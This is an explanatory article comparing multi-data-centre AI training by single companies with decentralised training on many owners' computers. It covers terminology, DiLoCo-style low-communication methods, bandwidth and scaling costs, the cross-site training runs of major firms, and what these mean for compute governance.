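# How multi-data-centre AI training differs from decentralised training on untrusted computers

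## Two kinds of training that share a name

Developers have traditionally trained large AI models inside a single data centre, a building or campus full of specialised processors. They can also train one model on machines that are far apart, in two quite different ways. In multi-data-centre training, one organisation links several distant data centres that it owns or controls by contract. In decentralised training, many independent parties pool their computers over the internet. Engineers, journalists and policy researchers call both "distributed" or "decentralised" training, often without making clear which they mean. The distinction matters because many proposals for regulating AI assume that a government can find the computers on which a developer trains a model and, if need be, order the developer to stop. A government could still give that order to a company that links its data centres,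 but a pool of computers with hundreds of owners may have nobody in charge to receive it.

### What training involves

A language model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. The computer takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the prediction slightly better. The list of these small changes is called the gradient. The computer applies the changes and moves on to the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of up to 63 million. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that this took about 235,000 updates.

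No single processor could do so much arithmetic in a useful time, so developers divide each batch among thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient from its own share of the data. The replicas then exchange and average their gradients so that they all start the next batch with the same parameters. This exchange is called synchronisation, and traditionally it follows every batch. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example of how much this can slow training. If a batch takes four seconds to process and the exchange takes one, communication takes up a fifth of the training time. Over the public internet the exchange might take 60 seconds, and the processors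 would then do useful work for only 6.25 per cent of the time.

This is the main reason developers kept everything in one building. Links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) or more, thousands of times the 100 megabits per second (Mbps) of a consumer connection, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's training run would have taken about 5,000 years over typical home connections, with upload speeds of about 60 Mbps and no change of method. Less importantly, one maintenance crew can reach all the hardware in a single building, and chips that share memory are less disrupted when some of them fail. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000, all in the same building, according to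 *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Methods that synchronise far less often, above all the DiLoCo family, have since made training over long distances much more practical, and both kinds of long-distance training can use them.

An early example of multi-data-centre training is Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models, which Google trained on its own AI chips in several data centres. *Gemini* (2023), the company's technical report, states that Google's network was fast enough to keep the usual synchronous method. Companies spread training across sites in large part because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, an amount that is very hard to obtain in one place.

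The usual example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters from the startup Prime Intellect. It was trained on GPUs on different continents that communicated over the internet. Projects of this kind have a different purpose, because their founders want open and sometimes collectively owned models as a counterweight to the largest technology companies.

### The proposed definitions

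Kryś, Sharma and Egan wrote their paper partly to give policy researchers separate terms for the two kinds of training. "Distributed" once meant only that a developer used several GPUs, a sense they regard as obsolete because every large model now needs thousands. They propose reserving "distributed training" for runs on "multiple physically distant pools of compute, with a central entity coordinating the process", and they accept "multi-data centre training" as another name for it. They use "decentralised training" for training that involves "community-provided compute pools and contributions without a central coordinating entity".

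A figure in the paper classifies training by how many parties contribute computers and how many places the computers are in. Its examples include xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised (Grok 3) | Distributed (GPT-4.5) |
| Many parties | "?" | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

The question mark stands for a hypothetical case in which several parties bring their computers to one site. Kryś and colleagues give no example and say little more about it. Sharing a site would remove the problem of slow links, but the owners would still have to agree on who may join, whether to check one another's work, and who gives the instructions. Distance and divided ownership are separate problems, and a training run can have either without the other.

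### How people actually use the words

Few other writers follow this convention. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) applies "decentralized" to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run in which one company would supply all the computers, spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States and joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. In December 2025, when Epoch AI wrote about training over the internet, it acknowledged that most people who hear "decentralized training" think first of individuals and small data centres pooling spare machines.

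*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, uses "decentralised training" in both senses. It introduces the term as a way for companies to spread their electricity demand over several sites, with the first Gemini model as an example, but also considers a network of ordinary computers. Two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, point out in the article that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time. That is a good reason for policymakers not to be alarmed about linked company sites, but it doesn't apply to machines with thousands of owners. The article sets those aside because Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier runs. Better training methods could weaken Erdil's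 argument without affecting the point about company ownership.

The word "distributed" is used no more consistently. Rahman uses it for small groups of processors connected over consumer internet lines, all run by one developer who is hiding from a regulator, and *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise uses it for training on small, unmonitored clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses it for training across large data centres that are far apart. Slides by an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reserve "distributed" for training inside one cluster and use "decentralized" for training across several. In one item of his newsletter Import AI, Clark (2025) reported that Prime Intellect had launched a "decentralized" run for its newest model and had trained INTELLECT-1 "in a distributed way".

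Some of this variation is harmless, but it misleads readers when a claim about one kind of training is applied to the other because they share a name. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Kryś, Sharma and Egan, yet it lists the lack of an off-switch in peer-to-peer networks among the challenges that "distributed training" creates. A reader who followed Kryś, Sharma and Egan's definition of the term would conclude that nobody can switch off Google's linked data centres.

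*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technical literature, calls both kinds of training "decentralized" and divides them into "community-driven" and "organizational" forms, according to who supplies the machines. This division is sensible and close to the line between decentralised and multi-data-centre training. But the survey counts runs across several clusters as well as several data centres, and it cites the Llama 3 report as an example of organisational decentralisation, although Meta's cluster was in one building.

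### Where the definitions fail

Under the definition that Kryś, Sharma and Egan propose, decentralised training has no central coordinating entity. They also write that no training protocol is fully decentralised yet, and in the slides for their conference talk, Kryś and colleagues add "to be achieved" in brackets after the condition. Read literally, the definition fits no existing protocol. Their figure uses INTELLECT-1 to represent decentralised training, but INTELLECT-1 has distant pools of compute and at least some central coordination, so it would fit their definition of distributed training, alongside GPT-4.5.

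The trouble arises because the figure is based on the number of parties and places, while the definition adds a condition about control. By number alone, INTELLECT-1 is in the right place in the figure. Kryś and colleagues explain that control comes in degrees. A run has algorithmic centralisation if synchronisation passes through a single server. It has operational centralisation if an organisation assigns work to the GPUs, monitors their status and manages resources. A project could remove the single server while an organisation still managed the run.

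A stricter standard has the same result. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, lists five properties of large-scale decentralised training:

- It needs no better connection than ordinary internet service.
- It can train models too large for any single participant's machine.
- Participants can come and go without disrupting the run.
- It survives some participants being actively malicious, which in Long's view rules out a master node.
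- It accommodates computers of unequal power.

Long, who works at Pluralis Research, a startup building such systems, found in December 2024 that no existing system combined all five.

People who build blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central owner, had much the same argument years earlier. In his 2017 essay *The meaning of decentralization*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, complains about popular diagrams that swap "distributed" and "decentralized". The version republished by the Foundation for Economic Education distinguishes three kinds of decentralisation. Architectural decentralisation depends on how many physical computers make up a system and how many of them can fail, political decentralisation on how many people or organisations control those computers, and logical decentralisation on whether the system could be cut in half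 and carry on or behaves as one object. A reply from the investment firm a16z, *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, argues that the word should be used only in the sense concerned with power. In Buterin's scheme, Google's linked data centres are architecturally decentralised to some extent and politically centralised. INTELLECT-1 is more politically decentralised, and both runs are logically centralised because each is meant to produce a single set of parameters.

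A definition of decentralised training that no run satisfies can still describe what developers are aiming for. But it is little use for classifying existing runs, and a regulator has to deal with whoever coordinates a run today. It works better to classify runs by who controls the computers and to treat coordination of the training as a separate question. INTELLECT-1 is then decentralised to the extent that its computers came from many independent parties, whatever role Prime Intellect played in running it.

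### Questions to ask of any run

The name leaves much about a training run unspecified, so it helps to ask who owns the machines, who decides who may join, whether participants are assumed to be honest, who coordinates the run and can stop it, and what connects the machines.

Developers often rent their processors. A company that rents from three cloud providers uses hardware with three owners, but it alone decides what the hardware does, so this is still multi-data-centre training. Kryś and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could split a run among providers in this way to keep each part below a reporting threshold.

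A training run with independent contributors can be permissioned, meaning somebody must approve them first, or permissionless, meaning anyone may join. Nous Research, another startup in the field, describes its Psyche network in *Democratizing AI* as open to anyone. Kryś, Sharma and Egan say that newcomers to a peer-to-peer network can contribute "trustlessly", by which they mean joining without a central authority's approval. The term is easily misread, because whether participants need approval is a separate question from whether they are honest. A project that approves its participants can still check everything they send.

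An untrusted participant is one whose work others have to check because it may be false, copied or harmful. "Volunteer" means only that the participant works without pay. Long describes an experiment in which volunteers trained a small language model on consumer hardware in 22 days, a job that would have taken a standard eight-GPU server more than three months. The organisers trusted these volunteers, admitting only computers on an approved list and assuming that every gradient was correct. Long's own proposal would pay strangers with part-ownership of the model in proportion to the computing they contribute. These participants would be untrusted, since the payment gives them a reason to fake the work. A cloud provider under contract is also paid but is generally trusted, while an anonymous volunteer with no interest in money may want to sabotage the model.

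Even a company that trusts everyone involved has to check for errors. Google expected faulty hardware to silently corrupt calculations every week or two while it trained Gemini Ultra. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how, for a later generation, Google immediately repeated any step that produced suspicious measurements. When participants are untrusted, the checks must also catch people who are trying to evade them.

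Whether anyone can stop a training run depends on how it is coordinated. If one organisation hands out the work or operates the server that synchronises the replicas, a government can at least approach that organisation, however many people own the computers. In a true peer-to-peer network, the participants would synchronise directly with each other and could replace any machine that dropped out, so shutting down one participant would achieve little.

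Network links also limit which training methods are practical. Epoch AI calculates that a 10 Gbps business internet connection could send a model's gradients in under a second only if the model had at most 560 million parameters. The 23-site corporate network it imagines would have dedicated fibre carrying 6 million Gbps between neighbouring sites. Private fibre usually indicates a single owner, and the public internet usually indicates many, but there are exceptions. In Rahman's scenario, one developer controls every machine but connects them over 100 Mbps consumer lines, and each site has no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Although the run has one owner and one coordinator, its small sites and slow connections would look much like a network of volunteers from the outside.

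## How distant machines train one model together

The methods that make long-distance training practical, for companies and volunteers alike, are modifications of data parallelism.

### Data parallelism and its traffic

The averaging of gradients after every batch can be written as a formula. If θ stands for the shared parameters and gₘ for the gradient from replica number m, each of the M replicas makes the same update:

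θ (new) = θ − γ × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

The learning rate, γ, sets the size of the change. Developers usually replace the simple subtraction with an optimiser such as AdamW, which adjusts the size of each parameter's change according to that parameter's recent gradients. Every replica puts the same average gradient into the same optimiser, so the copies remain identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

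A gradient contains one value for every parameter, so training a model with 10 billion parameters at 32 bits per value means sending 320 gigabits at every step. A 400 Gbps link inside a data centre carries this in 0.8 seconds, but a home connection with an upload speed of 60 Mbps takes about 89 minutes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, assumes that computing one step for a model of this size takes 0.8 seconds. Processors that fast would spend more than 99.9 per cent of their time waiting for the home connection.

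Even these times are a minimum, because the replicas also have to pass on the combined result. The study gives a lower bound for an exchange among R machines:

time ≥ (2N / W) × (1 − 1/R) + ε

N is the size of the gradient, W is the bandwidth and ε is the delay on the link. If we ignore the delay, the bound for two machines equals the simple figures above. For eight machines it is 1.75 times as high, which turns 89 minutes into about 2.6 hours, and it approaches double as the number of machines grows.

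### DiLoCo step by step

A replica that synchronises less often sends less. That is the idea behind DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. They adapted it from federated averaging, a technique for training a model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each round has five steps:

1. Every replica copies the shared parameters, so that θₘ = θ.
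2. Each replica trains alone for H inner steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW as the inner optimiser.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the old shared ones. The difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An outer optimiser uses Δ to update θ, and the next round starts from the result.

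Suppose that one parameter starts a round at 1.00, and that after H inner steps it stands at 0.90 in one replica and 0.94 in another. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, with an average of 0.08. If the outer optimiser simply subtracted the average, the shared value would become 0.92, halfway between the two replicas. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which also takes account of the direction of earlier rounds:

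v (new) = μ × v + Δ

θ (new) = θ − η × (Δ + μ × v (new))

Here v is a running total of past pseudo-gradients, μ determines how quickly old ones fade (Charles and colleagues set it at 0.9), and η is the outer learning rate. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimisers and found this one worked best. Each replica stores its AdamW records locally, so they add nothing to the traffic.

Suppose the replicas of the 10-billion-parameter model synchronise once every 100 steps and send 8-bit values instead of 32-bit ones. Each exchange is then 80 gigabits, which takes 0.2 seconds at 400 Gbps and about 22 minutes on the 60 Mbps home connection. Averaged over 100 steps, the exchange takes about 13 seconds per step on the home connection, down from 89 minutes. Synchronising less often cuts the traffic by a factor of 100, and sending shorter values cuts it by a further factor of 4, for a total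 reduction of 400 times.

Whether exchanging only once every 100 steps is enough depends on how fast the node computes. A node that takes 0.8 seconds per step finishes its 100 steps in 80 seconds and then waits 22 minutes. A slower node that needs 30 seconds per step works for 50 minutes between exchanges, so the same wait takes up a much smaller share of its time. A node can also be a whole data centre. Its processors use ordinary data parallelism over fast local links, and only the pseudo-gradients travel the long distance.

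### Sending the parameters in fragments

DiLoCo still sends everything at once and leaves the processors idle during the transfer. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronised them at different times. With two fragments and 100 inner steps, one fragment might synchronise at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. This lowers peak traffic without changing the total.

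The replicas also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined update arrives, each replica mixes it with the changes it has made meanwhile, for instance by averaging the two. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten inner steps raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.2 per cent. Douillard and colleagues advise a limit of five steps, because longer delays save little more time.

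Their last change was to send 4-bit values, although each replica still adds up the values it receives at 32 bits. The table shows the bandwidth, in Gbps, that a 10-billion-parameter model would need under each method in their simulation. The DiLoCo variants synchronise every 100 steps.

| Method | Processors busy 50% of the time | Busy 90% | Busy 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 104.8 | 222.3 | 471.5 |
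| DiLoCo | 1.7 | 16.0 | 104.8 |
| With fragments | 1.7 | 9.1 | 19.3 |
| With fragments and continued training | 1.7 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| With all three changes | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

A company can easily provide 1.7 Gbps between two data centres. A 60 Mbps home upload is only about a seventh of the 0.4 Gbps in the last row, although, as before, slower processors would need less. The simulation also ignores traffic inside each site. In the simulation, larger models can need less bandwidth. To keep processors busy 95 per cent of the time, the full method requires 2.0 Gbps for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.1 Gbps for one with 100 billion. The larger model has more data to send, but each step takes so much longer that the data can be sent more slowly.

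Douillard and colleagues also trained real models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. With two replicas, Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.10 terabytes, against 441 terabytes for data parallelism, and the final losses were almost identical (2.66 and 2.67). With four replicas, Streaming DiLoCo's loss rose to 2.73, but the gap with data parallelism shrank with longer training, to 2.47 against 2.45 after 250 billion tokens.

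The three changes may depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an independent attempt to use continued training without the fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with the settings from the original paper. Sending the model in fragments probably keeps training stable when updates arrive late, so a developer can't assume that each technique will work by itself.

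### Compressing what the replicas send

Quantisation uses fewer bits for each value, as in the 8-bit and 4-bit examples. Sparsification sends only some of the values, either the largest or a random selection. Sparsification saves a little less data than it appears to, because the receiver also has to know which parameters the values belong to.

Both methods discard information, and error feedback recovers some of it. The replica stores the difference between what it calculated and what it sent, and adds it to the next message. Suppose a replica can send only whole numbers, and it calculates 0.3 in each of three rounds. Without error feedback, it sends 0 every time. With error feedback, it sends 0 in the first round and saves 0.3. In the second round, it adds the saved 0.3 to the new 0.3, rounds the result up to 1, and saves −0.4. In the third, it rounds −0.1 to 0. It has sent a total of 1,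 close to the true total of 0.9.

Douillard and colleagues compared the two kinds of compression and found that going from 32 bits to 4 did no measurable harm, whereas replacing values with zero made the model significantly worse, especially when they chose the values at random. Other methods combine quantisation and sparsification. Epoch AI cites CocktailSGD, which used both to fine-tune existing models with up to 20 billion parameters. Some researchers have tried sending a single bit per value, but nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. Epoch AI is optimistic that the various techniques will permit much larger training runs, but warns that many are untested at scale or in combination and that some will fail.

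### What the savings cost

Unlike data parallelism, DiLoCo gives results that depend on the number of replicas. The replicas diverge as they train separately, and averaging their changes doesn't give the same result as training a single model. Longer intervals between synchronisations make this discrepancy worse, as does adding replicas while the total amount of training stays fixed.

The original DiLoCo experiments seemed to show no loss of quality. Douillard and colleagues took a model with 150 million parameters that had already been trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, and trained it for another 64,000 with eight replicas that synchronised every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity (another measure of prediction error) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of computing and data. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 increased perplexity by only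 2.9 per cent.

They also tried up to 64 replicas, but each replica did the same amount of training however many there were. The run with 64 therefore used eight times as much computing as the run with eight, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. This is weak evidence of what happens when a developer divides a fixed amount of computing among more replicas.

Charles and colleagues tested that directly. They trained each model on 20 tokens of text per parameter, divided each batch among one, two, four or eight replicas, and synchronised the replicas every 30 steps. They tuned the settings for models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion. The percentages in the table compare the final loss with that of data parallelism.

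| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo with a single replica does slightly better than ordinary data-parallel training because the outer optimiser helps even when there is nothing to average. Splitting training across replicas also harms larger models less, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Evidence above that size is limited. The gap between DiLoCo with four replicas and data-parallel training was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion, though the larger model's settings were not individually tuned, and no model above 2.4 billion was trained with eight replicas. However, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*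 (2026) reports that a later Google variant with eight replicas matched data-parallel training on standard tests in models with up to 9 billion parameters.

A difference of 1 or 2 per cent sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly as models grow that even a small improvement takes a lot of computing. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas:

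L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

Going from one replica to eight raises the predicted loss by about 2.4 per cent. Offsetting that would take a model about 28 per cent larger and, because larger models are trained on proportionally more text, about 1.6 times the compute. At 2.4 billion parameters, the study measured a smaller increase in loss of about 1.5 per cent, which corresponds to about 1.3 times the compute on the same curve. Epoch AI used the study to estimate a factor of 1.5.

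Epoch AI suggests that 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much FLOP as centralised training, assuming the requirement is multiplied by 1.5 with every eightfold increase in nodes. It calls this a naive extrapolation, and Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight replicas. They found that a different formula, with the number of replicas inside the exponent of N, predicted their results better, but they left the correct form as an open problem.

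Newer experiments suggest that a second eightfold increase in replicas raises the loss more than the first. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 178 million parameters on a fixed budget with up to 128 replicas; they believe earlier work had stopped at about 20. Going from one replica to eight raised DiLoCo's loss by 2.8 per cent, and going from eight to 64 raised it by another 8.3 per cent. With 128 replicas, the loss was 16.5 per cent higher than with data parallelism. Synchronising less often had a smaller effect, raising the loss by about 2 per cent when eight replicas synchronised every 240 steps instead of every 30. *LACCO* (2026) reports a similar rise in loss with more replicas in a model with 134 million parameters, from 2.941 with two to 3.143 with 16.

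These are very small models, and larger ones may do better. Part of the problem is that Horoi and colleagues divided a batch of 524,000 tokens among all the replicas, so with 128 replicas, each got only about 4,100 tokens per step. But a bigger model could still have this problem. If 10,000 replicas shared DeepSeek-V3's largest batches, of 63 million tokens, each would get about 6,300.

*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) explains that small shares of the batch matter because a gradient from a small batch is noisy. Data parallelism averages the gradients before the optimiser acts, which cancels much of the noise. In DiLoCo, each replica's optimiser acts on its own noisy gradient, and the averaging comes later. The results can therefore differ from the first step, before the replicas have drifted apart.

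Better optimisers can recover some of the loss. Horoi and colleagues changed the averaging so that a few strong directions no longer dominate the combined update, which reduced the gap at 128 replicas from 16.5 to 9.7 per cent. Belilovsky and colleagues changed the inner optimiser and found improvements with 8 to 96 replicas, and the gap to data parallelism narrowed as they increased model size and the amount of data. The published results suggest that the penalty is small for a company with a handful of data centres. These experiments have not tested anything close to a network with thousands of separate replicas.

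### The same method for any owner

DiLoCo's formulas are the same whoever owns the machines. H and the number of bits per value determine how much data each replica sends, whether the replicas are in eight Google data centres or belong to eight strangers.

The formulas also don't check whether a pseudo-gradient is genuine, and they give every replica's contribution equal weight in the average. If seven honest replicas all send Δ and the eighth sends −7Δ, the average is zero and the whole round's work is lost. A larger negative multiple of Δ would push the model backwards. The original paper describes DiLoCo as robust to machines that become unavailable, but a false contribution is much more dangerous than a missing one. Epoch AI treats trust as a separate challenge from bandwidth, but expects developers to overcome it. A project that accepts work from strangers needs some way to reject bad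 contributions before they enter the average.

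## Gemini, GPT-4.5 and the linking of company data centres

A company that trains a model across its own data centres mainly has to move data between the sites and cope with broken hardware. It doesn't have to guard against untrusted computers. Google and OpenAI have both described how they dealt with data movement and hardware failures, but have published very little about where the machines were.

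### What Google and OpenAI disclosed

Google trained Gemini Ultra on groups of 4,096 chips called SuperPods, placed in several data centres. It split a copy of the model across the chips in each SuperPod, which were joined by fast direct links, and used data parallelism between SuperPods, so the heaviest traffic stayed inside each one. A single program directed the whole run, according to *Gemini*. When a machine failed, Google restored the lost work from an intact replica's memory instead of from a saved file. This helped raise the share of time spent on useful training from 85 per cent in Google's earlier large runs to 97 per cent.

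For Gemini 2.5, Google linked several pods of 8,960 newer chips, again across more than one data centre and with a full exchange of gradients at every step. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Google's earlier system had to wait ten minutes or more for replacement machines, but *Gemini 2.5* describes a newer system that dropped the failed group of chips, lost tens of seconds, and carried on at about 97 per cent of normal speed. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, put the share of time spent usefully at 93 per cent for this run, compared with 97 per cent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. These figures cover every kind of failure, so they don't isolate the effect of the distance between data centres.

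Google's descriptions of these runs don't give the number of sites or the distances between them, so outsiders have had to guess. The conference slides by Kryś and colleagues include a map by the research firm SemiAnalysis of Google data centres in Iowa and Nebraska, with a distance of about 100 kilometres marked on it. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 used only two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. Both guesses fit Google's phrase "multiple datacenters", which could mean several buildings on the same campus.

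OpenAI has disclosed even less about GPT-4.5. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), has one sentence on hardware, which credits "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers". In a company video excerpted on *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the computing power OpenAI needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company turned to "multicluster training". He also said that the next tenfold increase in scale would depend on better handling of failures.

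A cluster is a group of processors on one fast network, and two clusters can be side by side. Kryś and colleagues therefore claimed more than Tootoonchian did when they used GPT-4.5 as their example of training in many locations. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft article about the company's newly linked sites, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its Azure cloud, said of the need to train across several regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on Azure months earlier, so if Russinovich was right, the model's clusters were probably in a single region.

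### Runs over known distances

Meta has given a fuller account of Llama 4, which it trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.3 per cent of the traffic in Meta's 100,000-GPU system passed between buildings. The links between buildings could carry only about a third to an eighth of what the machines on either side could send at full speed. It also reports that 99 per cent of messages arrived within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings. Light travels about 17 kilometres through optical fibre in 85 microseconds, so most of the buildings were probably within that distance of each other.

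Meta used ordinary data parallelism between the buildings. The processors could send the gradient for one layer of the model while they calculated the next, which hid much of the delay. Li and colleagues considered only methods that give the same result as training in one place, because approximations would make the model harder to tune and debug. This requirement excludes DiLoCo, even though it would save bandwidth.

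Meta now expects to train across regions more than 200 kilometres apart, with delays of up to several milliseconds. To prepare, Li and colleagues connected clusters through spools of fibre up to 500 kilometres long. They found that it can be better to put different layers of a model in different buildings and send the intermediate results between them than to use data parallelism over the long link. This can be true of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because adding more experts makes the gradients larger without adding as much computation. In tests and simulations, choosing these settings together made training up to 65 per cent faster than Meta's production settings.

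Nvidia has tested a much longer link, of about 1,000 kilometres, between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one Chicago data centre, then divided the same number of GPUs equally between the two cities. Split this way, the model trained at more than 96 per cent of its single-site speed, and the GPUs achieved 49 per cent of their theoretical maximum, down from 51 per cent.

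The exchange of gradients took three steps:

1. The GPUs in each data centre combined their gradients, leaving each GPU with one part of the local total.
2. GPUs holding the same part in Chicago and Ashburn exchanged and combined their totals over the long link.
3. Each data centre distributed the finished result among its own GPUs.

Each site combines its GPUs' gradients before sending them over the long link, so it sends them once instead of once for every GPU. Nvidia also cut the messages into pieces and sent them while other work continued. A signal took 21 milliseconds to reach the other site and return. Light would cover the 2,000-kilometre round trip through fibre in about 10 milliseconds, so the rest of the delay must have come from a longer cable route or the equipment along it.

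The Nvidia result is good evidence that processors can stay busy at this distance, but Nvidia did not report the link's bandwidth, how long the test ran, or whether anyone completed a model this way. The test also used only about 3 per cent as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama 4.

Microsoft has built a permanent connection of similar length. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft designed each site to hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs and wants them to work together on a single training job. It lists OpenAI among the users.

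Neither of Microsoft's two accounts of the project names a model trained across both sites. The more technical one, *Infinite scale* (2025), says the network also lets Microsoft assign different kinds of work to different sites. One site might train a model while another produces synthetic data for it, which requires far less communication than sharing gradients. A fast link between two data centres is therefore weak evidence that any single training run spans them.

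### Leased and owned fibre

Companies do not need to lay a new cable for every connection, because the United States has a large amount of "dark fibre", unused cable that is already in the ground. Kryś and colleagues expect large cloud companies to use it. Microsoft built some of the fibre for its AI network and repurposed some that it had acquired years before. It says this fibre totals 120,000 miles and increased its overall mileage by more than 25 per cent in one year. The industry usually counts each strand in a cable separately, so the routes are probably much shorter. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has said that Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres, according to Transformer.

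A company that controls the fibre doesn't have to share it with other people's traffic, and it can add bandwidth by using more strands or sending more colours of light through each one. It can do much less about delay, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of ordinary fibre. A signal between the two Fairwater sites therefore needs at least 5.5 milliseconds each way.

### Power as the motive

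Microsoft and Meta both attribute the move to separate sites largely to electricity. Microsoft says it put the second Fairwater site so far from the first because of where land and power were available. Li and colleagues write that grid limits prevent a single location from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs working in step. Nvidia, in an article about its networking products, also cites limits on cooling and floor space.

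Epoch AI explains why large amounts of power are hard to get in one place. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build expensive equipment for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than expected. Building several smaller sites in different areas would reduce the risk to each utility. Even the highest-capacity lines in the United States carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. Companies can generate their own electricity, but in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 gigawatt of off-grid power.

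Power is a less convincing explanation for the earlier runs. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 needed between 20 and 200 megawatts, with a central estimate of 40, which one large site could have supplied. Google may have used chips where it had already installed them. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI did not have enough computing power in one cluster, but he did not mention electricity in the published excerpts. In their slides, Kryś and colleagues give power constraints as the motive for multi-data-centre training, but add a question mark.

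### A 10-gigawatt run on paper

Epoch AI used a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run to examine how far ordinary synchronous training could spread if a company were willing to pay for the fibre. The calculations use 23 sites, and the appendix lists 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, with about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity each and 10.03 gigawatts in total. The article's subtitle wrongly mentions "a dozen sites", but the 12 largest would provide only 6.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI uses the plants to show that enough power exists within a manageable distance, and does not expect these particular ones to be available.

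The design works as follows:

1. Ten gigawatts would run about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30 per cent of their theoretical speed, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the amount used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI at the time.
2. The company would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion would be active for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.
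3. Each batch would contain 1.1 billion tokens, roughly the point at which larger batches stop being worthwhile. The run would then need about 1.8 million updates, with 4.8 seconds for each.
4. Epoch AI allows synchronisation to add no more than 5 per cent to the training time, or about 250 milliseconds per update.
5. The 23 sites would form a ring 4,800 kilometres long, and light would take 24 milliseconds to travel around it.
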